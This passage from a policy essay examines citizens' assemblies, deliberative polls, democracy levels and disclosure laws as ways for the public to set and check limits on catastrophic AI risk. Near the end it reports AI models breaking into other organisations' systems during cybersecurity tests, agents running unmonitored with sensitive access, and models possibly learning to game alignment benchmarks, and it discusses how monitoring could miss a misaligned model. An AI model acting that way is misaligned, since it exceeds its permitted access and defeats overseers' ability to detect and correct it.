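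It is fairer to judge the board by how it handled what people knew in 1976. According to Krimsky, members noticed that many assurances of safety rested on analogy and theory, with little data, and that results from ideal conditions might not hold in a working laboratory. They still allowed the research, but added precautions that they thought would burden researchers only slightly. Krimsky was praising his own board, but Wald and Meselson had no such reason to judge it favorably.

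The board also missed an important risk, bioterrorism. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA in those years, told the Crimson that the debate had "completely ignored" it and dealt almost entirely with accidents. The city probably contributed to this by instructing the board to review containment, monitoring and the handling of accidents such as fires. A citizens' panel on AI could overlook attackers in the same way if its instructions mentioned only malfunctions.

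The board also did not weigh everything that bears on acceptable risk. In its report, as Scheffler quotes it, the board was proud that its members never worried about Harvard and MIT losing money or researchers if the city banned the work. That kept the universities' interests out of the decision, but a board that ignored the losses from a ban could easily have banned too much.

Several conditions also made the board's job easier than a similar review of a frontier model would be. The moratorium stopped the research while the board worked, and the delay had little effect on Harvard because its laboratory would not be ready until May or June. AI developers would have to hold back a model for months to give a panel the same time to deliberate. Park and Thacher, activists in Science for the People, thought the board could resist the universities largely because scientists and technicians who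 disagreed with the universities lived nearby and were willing to testify. A panel on a new AI model could struggle to find such witnesses outside the company that built it.

### Choosing people by lot

Modern citizens' assemblies choose their members by lottery rather than leaving the choice to a city manager. In November 2025 the AI Center at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, and the University of Geneva held one for French-speaking Switzerland. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses. Of the people who received a letter, 734 filled in a questionnaire and 177 said they could attend all four days. The organisers then drew 40 of the 177 in a lottery weighted by age, sex, education and politics, so that the group would resemble the population.

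The weighting corrected some imbalances. People with a university education made up 44.0% of those who answered the questionnaire and 49.2% of the volunteers, and the lottery brought the figure down to 37.5%. But, as in the opinion polls, weighting could not correct for people's willingness to take part. Only about one in forty of those invited volunteered to spend two weekends discussing AI, and they may have been unusually curious or worried.

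Members hear experts and question them, then discuss the issue in small groups with a trained facilitator. They bring their ideas back to the whole assembly, which votes. The Swiss members spent the first day learning about AI and talking with two national politicians. On the second day, they heard more experts and sorted their concerns into eight groups. They cut these to five on the third day, and on the fourth they wrote proposals and voted on the final wording.

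A deliberative poll also uses a random sample and small groups, but participants don't have to agree on anything. Organisers first survey them, then give them a briefing with arguments on both sides. The small groups discuss the briefing and choose questions for a panel of experts. Participants then retake the survey, and the organisers report how opinions have changed.

The best deliberative polls have a control group, whose members answer both surveys but don't deliberate. Suppose support for a rule rises from 50% to 62% among participants, and from 50% to 58% in the control group, perhaps because of an accident in the news. Then only four of the twelve points come from the deliberation. Without a control group, the organisers would probably attribute all twelve to it.

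### Assemblies and polls on AI

Zhang's team ran the first national assembly on AI governance in the United States, which she describes in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (2024). Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has organised much larger events with AI companies. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* summarises one with Meta, and the lab's *People Shaping AI* announces the results of another with six companies.

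| Event | Participants | Subject | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Public Assembly on High Risk AI, 2023 | 40 US residents, over eight days | AI that uses search histories, health records, faces and administrative data | None mentioned |
| Third Meta Community Forum, October 2024 | About 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey | How AI agents should behave towards users | About 1,000 people |
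| Industry-Wide Forum, November 2025 | 503 people in the United States and India | How companies should develop and deploy AI agents | None mentioned |
| Swiss citizens' assembly, November 2025 | 40 residents, over four days | Any AI issue the members chose | None |

The American assembly met by video and heard eight computer scientists and ethicists. By the end, nearly all the members said they knew enough to tell someone what AI is and does. That is encouraging, although people can feel informed without being so. Zhang had said beforehand in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* that surveys before and after the assembly would show whether members' knowledge had increased. Her later article reports only what members thought they had learned, not whether they became more or less favourable to AI.

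The members' conclusions were mostly about responsibility. More of them blamed developers and deployers for harm than blamed individual users, though they held users responsible for misuse. A majority wanted government agencies and courts, rather than developers, to decide who is accountable. The members also agreed that an AI system that violates people's rights does serious harm even when it is "technically correct". A computer scientist can measure a face recognition system's error rate, but the members were judging what should count as harm when the system is right.

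In Switzerland, the members agreed on 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit ethical compliance, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans. In the exit survey, which 39 of the 40 members completed, they reported on average that they had become more favourable to AI. The change was statistically significant, but it was based on members' own accounts of how their views had changed.

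Meta's forum provides better evidence, because it had a control group and measured opinions before and after. Participants in several countries became much more positive about AI's benefits. In Turkey, the share who had used AI tools rose from nearly 70% to 84%. Participants also learned some facts about AI but still had difficulty with technical points such as hallucinations, the false or nonsensical answers that models sometimes produce. This gives some reason to doubt that citizens could read a model's test results, which can involve much harder ideas, such as confidence intervals.

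After deliberating, more participants agreed that AI agents help people become creative, but fewer agreed that people would feel less lonely with AI. A generally warmer feeling about AI would have raised agreement with both statements. Among the 19 proposals they discussed, participants tended to prefer those that gave users control, such as letting people choose whether an agent remembers their past behaviour.

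Participants in the Industry-Wide Forum favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about using them in medicine and finance. They were open to these riskier uses if the agents had safeguards, such as having to ask for approval before completing an action. The announcement has no information on how many participants changed their minds or whether they knew more at the end.

An earlier deliberative poll, reported in *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (*AI & Society*), did have a control group. It covered using AI to help decide where to settle refugees, which unemployed people to put on work programmes, and whom to release on parole. Participants learned more about these uses and became more supportive of them.

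### Learning or persuasion?

In events that reported a change in participants' overall view of AI, participants generally became more favourable towards it. Brauner and colleagues found that AI experts see more benefit and less risk in AI than the German public does, so this change brings participants closer to the experts. Participants may have feared AI because it was unfamiliar and become calmer as they learned about it. Or they may have come to like it more because they spent days thinking about it at an event its makers helped to organise.

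A control group can show that the event changed people's minds, but not whether better knowledge or a slanted briefing did it, because its members receive no briefing. Organisers could find out by randomly giving groups different briefings, such as one from a developer, one from researchers who worry about catastrophe, and one from an independent editor. If all three groups ended up with similar views, it would matter much less who wrote the briefing.

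Stanford had civil society groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, check the Industry-Wide Forum's materials for balance and accuracy, and some of these groups also answered participants' questions. But Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft were partners in the forum, and most of these companies have an interest in people trusting AI agents. The subject also suited them, because a forum on how an agent should ask for permission can improve a product, whereas one on whether to release the agent could block its release.

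Universities have interests too. The main expert at the Swiss assembly was Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center, which was the host, the organiser and one of the two funders. Two of the 20 proposals called for more support for AI research, and one named EPFL among the places to fund. The members may well have reached that view independently, since 57% of the people who answered the earlier questionnaire trusted universities to develop AI responsibly and only 10% trusted technology companies. The members rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, but members can judge only whether the experts they heard were fair, and would have trouble noticing an argument that nobody presented.

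The small assemblies are also unreliable for measuring public opinion. If 55% of a population supports a proposal, a random group of 40 will have a majority against it about one time in five, compared with about one time in 80 for a group of 503. Britain's People's Panel on AI, which followed events around the AI Safety Summit in 2023, had only eleven members.

The size of a citizens' panel matters less for how well it reasons than for how well it represents the public. In Cambridge, eight voting members were enough to question the experts and write workable rules, but they heard 75 hours of testimony, while the American assembly planned for about 40 hours in all. A few hundred people who meet briefly may represent the public better but understand the subject less well. A body that proposes safety rules could therefore be small and take a long time, but one that chooses a risk limit in the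 public's name needs to be large enough that another draw of citizens would probably give a similar answer.

### The question nobody has put to them

None of these AI assemblies, panels or forums was asked to set a limit on catastrophic risk or to judge whether a particular frontier model was safe to release. Most had subjects that left little room for either question. The Swiss members chose their own issues, but none of their 20 proposals dealt with catastrophe. Yet 63% of respondents to the earlier questionnaire had been very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The closest the members came was a statement in their preamble that AI should have less capacity to make decisions on its own.

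The claim that ordinary people could set such a limit rests mainly on Cambridge, a single case with hand-picked members and a different technology. The Cambridge board decided which precautions each experiment needed, using categories the NIH had already drawn up, but it never had to choose a probability. Its task resembles deciding which safeguards a capable AI model must have, which suggests that lay people could help with that if experts first sorted models by what they can do. Choosing between a one-in-10,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of disaster may be harder, because few people have an intuitive sense of the difference.

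The AI events weaken one objection to public involvement, that people can't learn enough about the technology to discuss it sensibly. But they offer almost no evidence on whether people can assess a model, which requires more than knowing what AI is. Organisers could test this cheaply by showing several groups the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which AI made no significant difference to novices' success, and letting them question experts on both sides. A competent group should notice that the trial was too small to rule out a doubling of that success.

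A test for the risk limit would have to look at consistency between groups, since no limit is correct in the way a calculation is. Meta's forum was in effect five separate deliberations, one in each country. Organisers could do the same within one country by giving five random groups the same briefing on catastrophic AI risk. If the groups chose yearly limits between one in 100,000 and one in 300,000, a legislature could reasonably treat that range as the public's considered view. But if one group chose one in 1,000 and another chose one in ten million, the limit would depend mostly on which people were selected.

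## What power should a citizens' assembly have over AI risk?

Even if five random groups of citizens did choose similar limits on AI risk, a government or company could ignore them. Ovadya and colleagues' Democracy Levels scale measures how much power over a decision an authority, such as a company or a ministry, has handed to a democratic process. They modelled it partly on the levels of automation in self-driving cars. Their example is a set of rules on persuasion by AI, but the scale works just as well for a risk limit.

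| Level | What the democratic process does | Example for a risk limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The authority sets the limit alone |
| 1 | Informs | Citizens recommend a limit, and the authority does what it likes with it |
| 2 | Specifies | The citizens' limit takes effect unless the authority rejects it under rules fixed beforehand |
| 3 | Binds | The citizens' limit takes effect, and the authority has no veto |
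| 4 | Starts automatically | A binding process begins whenever, say, a model reaches a new tier of capability |
| 5 | Governs itself | Citizens also control when and how such processes happen, with checks and balances |

A higher level isn't always better, because it could bind a government to a badly informed decision. Ovadya and colleagues therefore judge separately whether a process is representative, well informed and hard to manipulate. Meta's Oversight Board reaches level 4 when it rules on individual posts, since the company has to obey, but the board wasn't designed to represent the public.

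### What citizens would decide under each proposal

In August 2026 the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposed a worldwide constitution for AI in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. The process would have three tiers, because nobody knows how much time there is. First, chatbots would ask hundreds of millions of users what AI should do for them, what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it. AI models would turn the answers into a short draft within months. People would then discuss the draft together online, with help from AI facilitators, and correct it. Finally, local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, would pass their conclusions to a global assembly, which could ratify, amend or replace the text. Landemore would have preferred to start with in-person meetings, much as *Why picking citizens at random could be the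 best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) had suggested.

No court could enforce this constitution. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Campaigners cite the declaration, and governments that break it damage their reputations, though she concedes that many signatories break it daily. So for companies and governments, the constitution would be at level 1. It also might not contain a risk limit. For instance, a rule that AI must never help anyone build a biological weapon doesn't specify how often a safeguard may fail.

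A month later, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, addressed the speed of development in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026). On 12 September, Dario Amodei had called for AI models to improve more slowly and promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Sam Altman made the same promise within hours. Landemore and Tang doubted that this would end the race, because the companies fear one another, as do the US and Chinese governments.

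They compare the race to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters catch a stag only if they all stay, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 3 to each AI company, racing is worth 2 whatever the others do, and slowing down while anyone else races is worth 0. A company should then slow down only if it is more than two-thirds sure that all its rivals will. If it has five rivals and each is independently 90% likely to slow down, the chance that all five do is 59%, so the company races. If inspections raised its confidence in each rival to 95%, the chance would be 77%, and the company would slow down.

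But inspections can have this effect only if rivals believe them. Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators who are engaged by the companies and apply the companies' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. A competitor may suspect them of leniency, and even honest evaluators can confirm only that a company is within its own limit. One company could pass with a limit of one in 1,000 and another with one in 10,000, and either could loosen its limit before the next inspection. Tang (2026) had also argued, in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, that voluntary pledges were no substitute for international cooperation.

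Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. It could in principle set the same threshold for every company, which would remove one reason for distrust. But its members could not examine a model themselves, so rivals would still have to trust whoever did. The proposal also depends on the race being a stag hunt. If a company prefers leading its rivals to a shared slowdown, it will race even when it trusts them completely, and only enforcement could stop it.

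A more modest proposal relies on the government's power as a customer. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) suggests a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years. After three months of briefing, they would choose three constitutions, documents that set out the values a model should follow. AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures could submit candidates. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would evaluate the candidates without choosing among them. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three.

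This is close to level 4 within federal purchasing, since the choice would bind agencies and a new council would take office every two years. Companies could still refuse and give up the contracts, though Frazier expects few to do so. A constitution affects risk because it influences which requests a model refuses. But a company could train a model on an approved constitution and still protect the model poorly against hackers. The council would also have no say over the model's release.

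### Matching the power to the task

An essay from August 2026, *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, divides AI governance into four tasks and assesses whether an assembly suits each one. It concludes that an assembly is best suited to stating what a society values and how much risk it will accept. Altman recently said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the benefits of AI. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. An assembly could make it slowly and in public, and its members wouldn't need to know how any particular model works.

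An assembly is a poor choice for diagnosing an incident, such as an AI agent's break-in at another company, because the work is urgent and needs specialists.

Emergency responses also have to be fast, but the essay suggests that citizens could set limits in advance on what officials may do. For instance, before Commerce took Fable 5 off the market in June, an assembly could have decided that officials may withdraw a model for two weeks if it can produce a working cyber weapon, and must then publish their reasons or let it return. Officials could have acted the same day, and Anthropic would have known what officials had to show.

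An assembly could review afterwards whether the institutions had acted legitimately. This job suits people with no stake in the agency or the company, but they would need access to the documents. They would also have little to judge the officials by unless somebody had set a standard first. A review of the Fable ban would have struggled for lack of such a standard.

Values and diagnosis overlap more than the essay suggests. Engineers can establish that an agent copied a customer database, but whether that is serious enough to withdraw the model depends partly on values. An assembly would do better to define a few grades of seriousness in advance, with examples, than to ask for a response to any "serious incident" and leave the engineers to interpret the term.

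### When citizens can only advise

AI companies have mostly asked for advice. In 2023 OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme chose ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and paid them to develop ways of collecting the public's views. Landemore, who advised the programme, writes that it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support. The programme barely reaches level 1 because the teams were building prototypes.

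The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, also worked with OpenAI in 2023 to find out which AI risks mattered most to people. It surveyed a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans and held a roundtable. In a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang summarised the findings by saying that nobody wanted OpenAI to adjust "a monoculture for everyone" behind closed doors, and that people wanted the company to be more accountable to its users. But the exercise was level 1 at most, since OpenAI could learn what people feared and still decide for itself what to do about it.

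Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, another 2023 project with the same organisation, had a more visible effect. About 1,000 Americans proposed and evaluated principles for an AI model. Anthropic removed duplicates, changed the wording slightly and trained a research model on the result. Landemore reports that in some areas this model's answers were less biased than those of a model trained on Anthropic's own principles. Anthropic later used one of the public's principles to train a model that it released.

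Ovadya and colleagues place the project at level 1. It could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had set its rules in advance for editing and rejecting the public's principles, and level 3 if it had also bound itself to adopt those principles. Neither change would have required different citizens or a longer discussion. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution, which, according to Landemore, a small internal team wrote with input from the model and a few outside experts. The company can reach more people than that, since its AI interviewer questioned nearly 81,000 users in a week in 2025.

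Governments also take advice selectively. France's climate convention brought together 150 people chosen by lot to find fair ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter" to voters, parliament or the ministries. In June 2020 they gave him 149. He rejected three almost at once, including a lower motorway speed limit and a tax on dividends, and the government and parliament weakened or dropped many others before passing a climate law in 2021. The members gave the government's response an average grade of 3.3 out of 10. Macron's promise had sounded like at least level 2, but there was no agreed procedure for rejecting a proposal, so in practice the convention was at level 1.

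An assembly that only gives advice can still influence the law. Rentoul (2026), in *Democracy without division*, is sceptical of rule by lottery and describes the French convention as Macron's failed attempt to get round opposition to green fuel taxes. But he credits Irish assemblies with helping politicians overcome inertia on same-sex marriage and abortion, which both then went to referendums. In Taiwan, 447 people drawn by lot discussed adverts that used AI to impersonate famous people. They supported making platforms liable for victims' losses, among other measures, and a law passed with votes from several parties. But few people campaign for scam adverts, while a strict limit on AI risk could cost some of the world's richest companies a great deal of money, so it would probably meet resistance more like that in France.

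### Why should everyone else defer?

A binding assembly could not be ignored in this way, but the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects in *Democracy without Shortcuts* that it would require everyone else to defer to it blindly. A random sample resembles the population when it first meets, but its members then spend days hearing evidence, and some change their minds. By the end they may no longer think like the people they are supposed to represent, who haven't heard the same arguments.

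Suppose most of a country wants to limit the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe to one in a million, but an assembly chooses one in 10,000 after two weeks of briefings. A woman who still wants the stricter limit has to live with the looser one. She doesn't know whether the briefings would have persuaded her too, and she can't vote the members out. Brennan and Freiman likewise observe in *Demographic Tokenism in Lottocracy* that lottery systems give political power to at most a small number of citizens, even if the membership matches the population.

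One reply is that people already defer to AI executives, whose reasons they often can't read and whom they can't dismiss either. That makes an assembly look better than the present arrangement, but it doesn't show that an assembly should overrule an elected parliament. Publishing the evidence and each side's reasons is a more useful reply, because it would make the deference less blind. This would work for a risk limit but badly for approving a particular model, because members who had read secret test results could not explain their decision to outsiders.

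Lafont would still have assemblies challenge policies and provoke public debate, but leave the decision to ordinary politics. Level 2 preserves much of this while making the assembly harder to ignore. A law could let the assembly's limit take effect after ninety days unless the legislature rejected it in a recorded vote and gave its reasons. Under such a rule, the French government could not have let proposals lapse through inaction, and voters who disliked the outcome would have had someone to hold responsible. For a national risk limit, this seems better than giving the assembly either a purely advisory role or binding power. Its main weakness is that legislators afraid of the subject could let a bad limit take effect by doing nothing.

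### Speed and the agenda

Landemore starts with a consultation through chatbots because she fears there isn't time for a worldwide series of assemblies. DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, suggests that some delay may be useful, because deliberation may slow decisions just enough for them to be legitimate and take safety into account. Ovadya and colleagues argue that democratic processes needn't be very slow if somebody invests in better ones, and that companies could adopt them faster than governments can regulate.

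A risk limit that covers many models leaves time to hold an assembly, but it may later need to be revised quickly. A standing body such as Frazier's council could respond faster than a new assembly because its members would already be chosen and trained. If AI models became much more capable during the council's term, the testing centre could call the members back and suggest amendments.

Control of the agenda is a more serious problem. At level 1, the authority decides when to consult people and what to ask. A company could ask every year how friendly its chatbot should be and never ask whether to release the next one. Automatic triggers, as at level 4, would take away the authority's control over timing. An assembly would also need the right to add questions and call its own witnesses. Otherwise it could leave out a risk, as the Cambridge board left out bioterrorism.

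Frazier's proposal would let the public add constitutions to the list, which is a real safeguard, but experts in government and industry would compile the council's training materials. The testing centre, which answers to the administration, would probably vet those materials. An administration that disliked a constitution on the list might not need to remove it if it could influence how members learned about it.

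In Landemore's consultation, AI companies' models would both ask the questions and summarise the answers. She cites a comparison by *The Economist* of 25 frontier models with surveys from 88 countries, which found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. Summaries by such models could omit views that are common in much of the world. Landemore suggests having several models debate the draft to record their disagreements, but admits that a few companies would still control them all. Her later stages, in which people correct the draft themselves, are therefore essential. If time ran out after the first stage, the companies would have largely produced the final text.

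### Representing the world

The all-affected principle supports a global assembly, since an AI catastrophe would cross borders. If such an assembly had 100 members in proportion to population, about 18 would come from India, 17 from China and four from the United States. A country of ten million people would have an almost nine in ten chance of having no member. The American government would be unlikely to let a body with 96 foreign members decide how fast American companies can develop AI. Giving the United States more seats might win its consent, but would give people elsewhere less reason to accept the result.

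Members from some countries could also be in danger if they contradicted their governments. A Chinese or Russian member might vote as officials wished, and other governments would suspect this even if it were untrue. This is a particular problem for Landemore and Tang, who need rivals to find the assembly credible. A consultation through chatbots would avoid the shortage of seats, but it would miss the roughly two billion people who don't use the internet. Landemore accepts that this would limit its legitimacy, but replies that many early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected them rather than throwing them out. But women had to wait a long time for this, and an early mistake about AI might be much harder to correct.

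Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that organisers were setting up a permanent global assembly, with climate as its first subject. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants community assemblies and global deliberation to be part of international AI governance, and in July 2026 it published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A global assembly could realistically aim to advise governments. Its advice would be more useful if it reported the risk limits that members from each region preferred, since a single worldwide figure could hide a large disagreement.

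### Panels or lasting groups?

Some critics of assemblies think that democracy depends less on calm discussion among strangers than on organised groups that repeatedly compete and bargain. They draw on the philosopher John Dewey, who argued that a public forms when people affected by a problem recognise it and act together. Unlike a panel that disbands after four weekends, a union or a patients' association can keep up the pressure for years after a decision, and it may accept a defeat because it expects another chance.

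David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* describes how the rules for allocating donated kidneys in the United States came out of a struggle of this kind. Doctors and scientists dominated the early debate about an algorithm that would help decide which patients got a transplant. Patients and donors' families then joined in, with different ideas of what was fair. The compromise took ten years to reach, and not everyone was happy with it, but most of those involved could accept it.

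AI developers would release dozens of models in ten years. Kidney patients know who they are, but nobody knows who would die in an epidemic that an AI model helped to start, so the possible victims are unlikely to form an association. The companies that would pay for stricter limits are already organised. A lottery helps because it gives seats to people who would never have thought of lobbying, but they will need allies after they go home. If unions, patients' groups and security researchers had the right to bring evidence to the assembly, and to demand a new one when a limit was failing, they would have a reason to defend its decisions in the years between meetings.

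## Can disclosure narrow the gap between experts and the public?

Citizens who have set a risk limit still need to find out whether companies keep to it. Suppose a legislature, on the advice of a citizens' assembly, allows a model's safeguards to fail at most once in 10,000 dangerous requests. A voter who wants to know whether a new model complies may not have the test results. Even with the results, she may not be able to tell whether the testers tried hard enough to make the safeguards fail. And even if she can tell, she may have no way to stop the release.

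Disclosure means that AI developers publish their safety frameworks, test results and incident reports. By itself, it only gives voters the facts they were missing. It helps them interpret those facts if someone presents them in a usable form, and it helps them act only if they, or someone accountable to them, have a decision to make.

### Hygiene grades and small print

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared disclosure policies on subjects from mortgage lending to toxic chemicals. They found that disclosure tends to work when people can use the information in a decision they already make, and when the organisations that disclosed it notice those decisions and respond. For example, diners see a restaurant's hygiene grade in the window while deciding where to eat, and an owner with a C can see them go elsewhere. The colour-coded terrorism alerts that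 the US government introduced in 2002 were much less useful, because a traveller who learned that the threat had risen from yellow to orange had nothing in particular to do about it.

Los Angeles County introduced its grade cards in 1998. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. But *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) showed that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit southern California before the cards were introduced. Illness then fell just as much in nearby counties that had not changed their grading, so the cards may have improved scores without making anyone healthier.

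AI developers could likewise improve their published results without reducing the danger. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has made its models safer or only taught them to do well on alignment benchmarks.

AI also lacks the conditions that made the cards promising. Diners can choose another restaurant, but cancelling a chatbot subscription doesn't protect anyone from an engineered epidemic. For the largest risks, disclosure has to reach people who can do more than switch products, such as legislators, regulators, insurers and big customers.

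Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandated disclosure usually fails. Legislators like it because it costs the government little and looks like action, but most people don't read the notices, and those who do often can't understand or use them. Each new notice competes with all the others for attention. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think people mostly want advice rather than data. Their argument is a good reason not to expect voters to read system cards, but it is weaker against documents meant for specialists, because their examples are largely consumer decisions, such as loans, medical consent and online contracts.

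In *A Question of Trust* (2002), the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that publishing more information doesn't help people trust the right institutions unless they can assess it, for instance by checking part of it or questioning whoever supplied it. By that standard, one result that outsiders can check may be more useful than many pages of assurances.

### What three states require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

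| What the developer must provide | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public | Reviewed yearly, with major changes published within 30 days |
| Summary of a new model's catastrophic risk assessment, including any role for outside evaluators | The public | By the time of release |
| Report of a critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
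| Warning of imminent danger of death or serious injury | A public authority | Within 24 hours |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |

The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report serious dangers. Companies may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger security if published, but they must describe in general terms what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

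New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has already opened registration for these developers. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

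The frameworks and incident reports supply facts, though many go only to officials. Illinois's audits should help with interpretation, because an auditor can judge evidence that a voter can't. The fines let a state act against a company that hides an incident or breaks its own framework. None of these measures sets a public limit on risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, but it sets no maximum acceptable probability for one.

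A company that must follow a framework it writes itself may have a reason to promise less. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, complained that Anthropic was the first company to supplement its own safety policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework", which has no binding rules on models used inside the company. He also objected to a draft federal bill from Anthropic that would override significant parts of state law. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Dario Amodei defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also pointed out that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than California passed. But a citizen who wants to know what Anthropic has promised now has to know which document a court could hold it to.

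A simpler weakness of incident deadlines is that a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while assembling transcripts for the evaluation group METR, staff realised that the search had missed a set containing a fourth incident, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a wider search of 481 million transcripts, of which an AI model reviewed 9.2 million. The wider search found nothing else as serious.

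A 15-day deadline that runs from discovery would not have shortened those seven months. Anthropic published the incidents even though they probably fell outside SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. The prospect of an outsider reading the transcripts seems to have helped more than a deadline could have.

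### What developers publish

Developers usually publish far more than these laws demand. A system card may run past 200 pages and typically covers what a model can do, how testers tried to get round its safeguards, and whether it deceived anyone in tests. Some cards include an outside evaluator's findings. For the Mythos 5.1 card, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, interviewed a member of staff, and had ten business days to run some of its own tests. METR wrote the summary, Anthropic had a chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text.

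Few people could estimate danger from 212 scores, and experts have trouble too. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities, because the tasks weren't hard enough. Publishing those results more fully would not have provided that limit.

Companies differ greatly in how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) scored developers on 100 indicators. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happens once people use their models. The average score was 40, down from 58 the year before, but the researchers had revised the indicators and added new companies, so the fall doesn't mean that every developer had become more secretive. The index measures how much companies disclose,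 not how safe their models are, so a company could score well by publishing alarming results.

### A risk report and its reviewers

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page *Risk Report* on its models. The report breaks its argument about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, into eight claims. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that remains unknown is "very unlikely". Another is that if it did exist, Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

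A patient lay reader could have learned a good deal from the public version. In it, Anthropic lays out its argument, admits that models may have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes, and describes in an appendix how it monitors them. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security specialists, noted that the misalignment rating had risen from "very low" to "low" and that the filters for chemical and biological dangers had an eleven-month gap, which Anthropic hadn't noticed at the time. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* goes through the other admissions one by one. They include something companies don't usually volunteer, a case of AI agents running unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources.

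METR's reviewers read the internal version of Anthropic's risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

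A reader of the public version could see that Anthropic had removed material, but not that the missing examples would have made the monitoring look worse. She could reasonably have trusted the monitoring more than METR did. Knowing more about machine learning would have helped her criticise the argument, but she still would not have known what was in those examples.

The reason a risk is low matters as much as whether it is low. Two models could each have a one-in-ten chance of being misaligned. The first has a 1% chance of being capable of causing a catastrophe, and monitoring would miss half of its attempts. The second has a 50% chance of being capable enough, but monitoring would miss only 1% of its attempts. If these chances are independent, each model has a one-in-2,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and a company could honestly give both the same rating. But if a successor to the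 first model has a 50% chance of being capable enough, with the same monitoring and the same chance of misalignment, its risk is one in 40.

METR's reasons for agreeing with Anthropic suggest that Anthropic's models were more like the first. If so, a rating of "low" may no longer hold after the next big improvement. A legislator can see this without understanding neural networks, but somebody has to tell her what the rating depends on.

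METR was also relying on Anthropic's account. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but Anthropic removed nothing and the conclusions didn't change.

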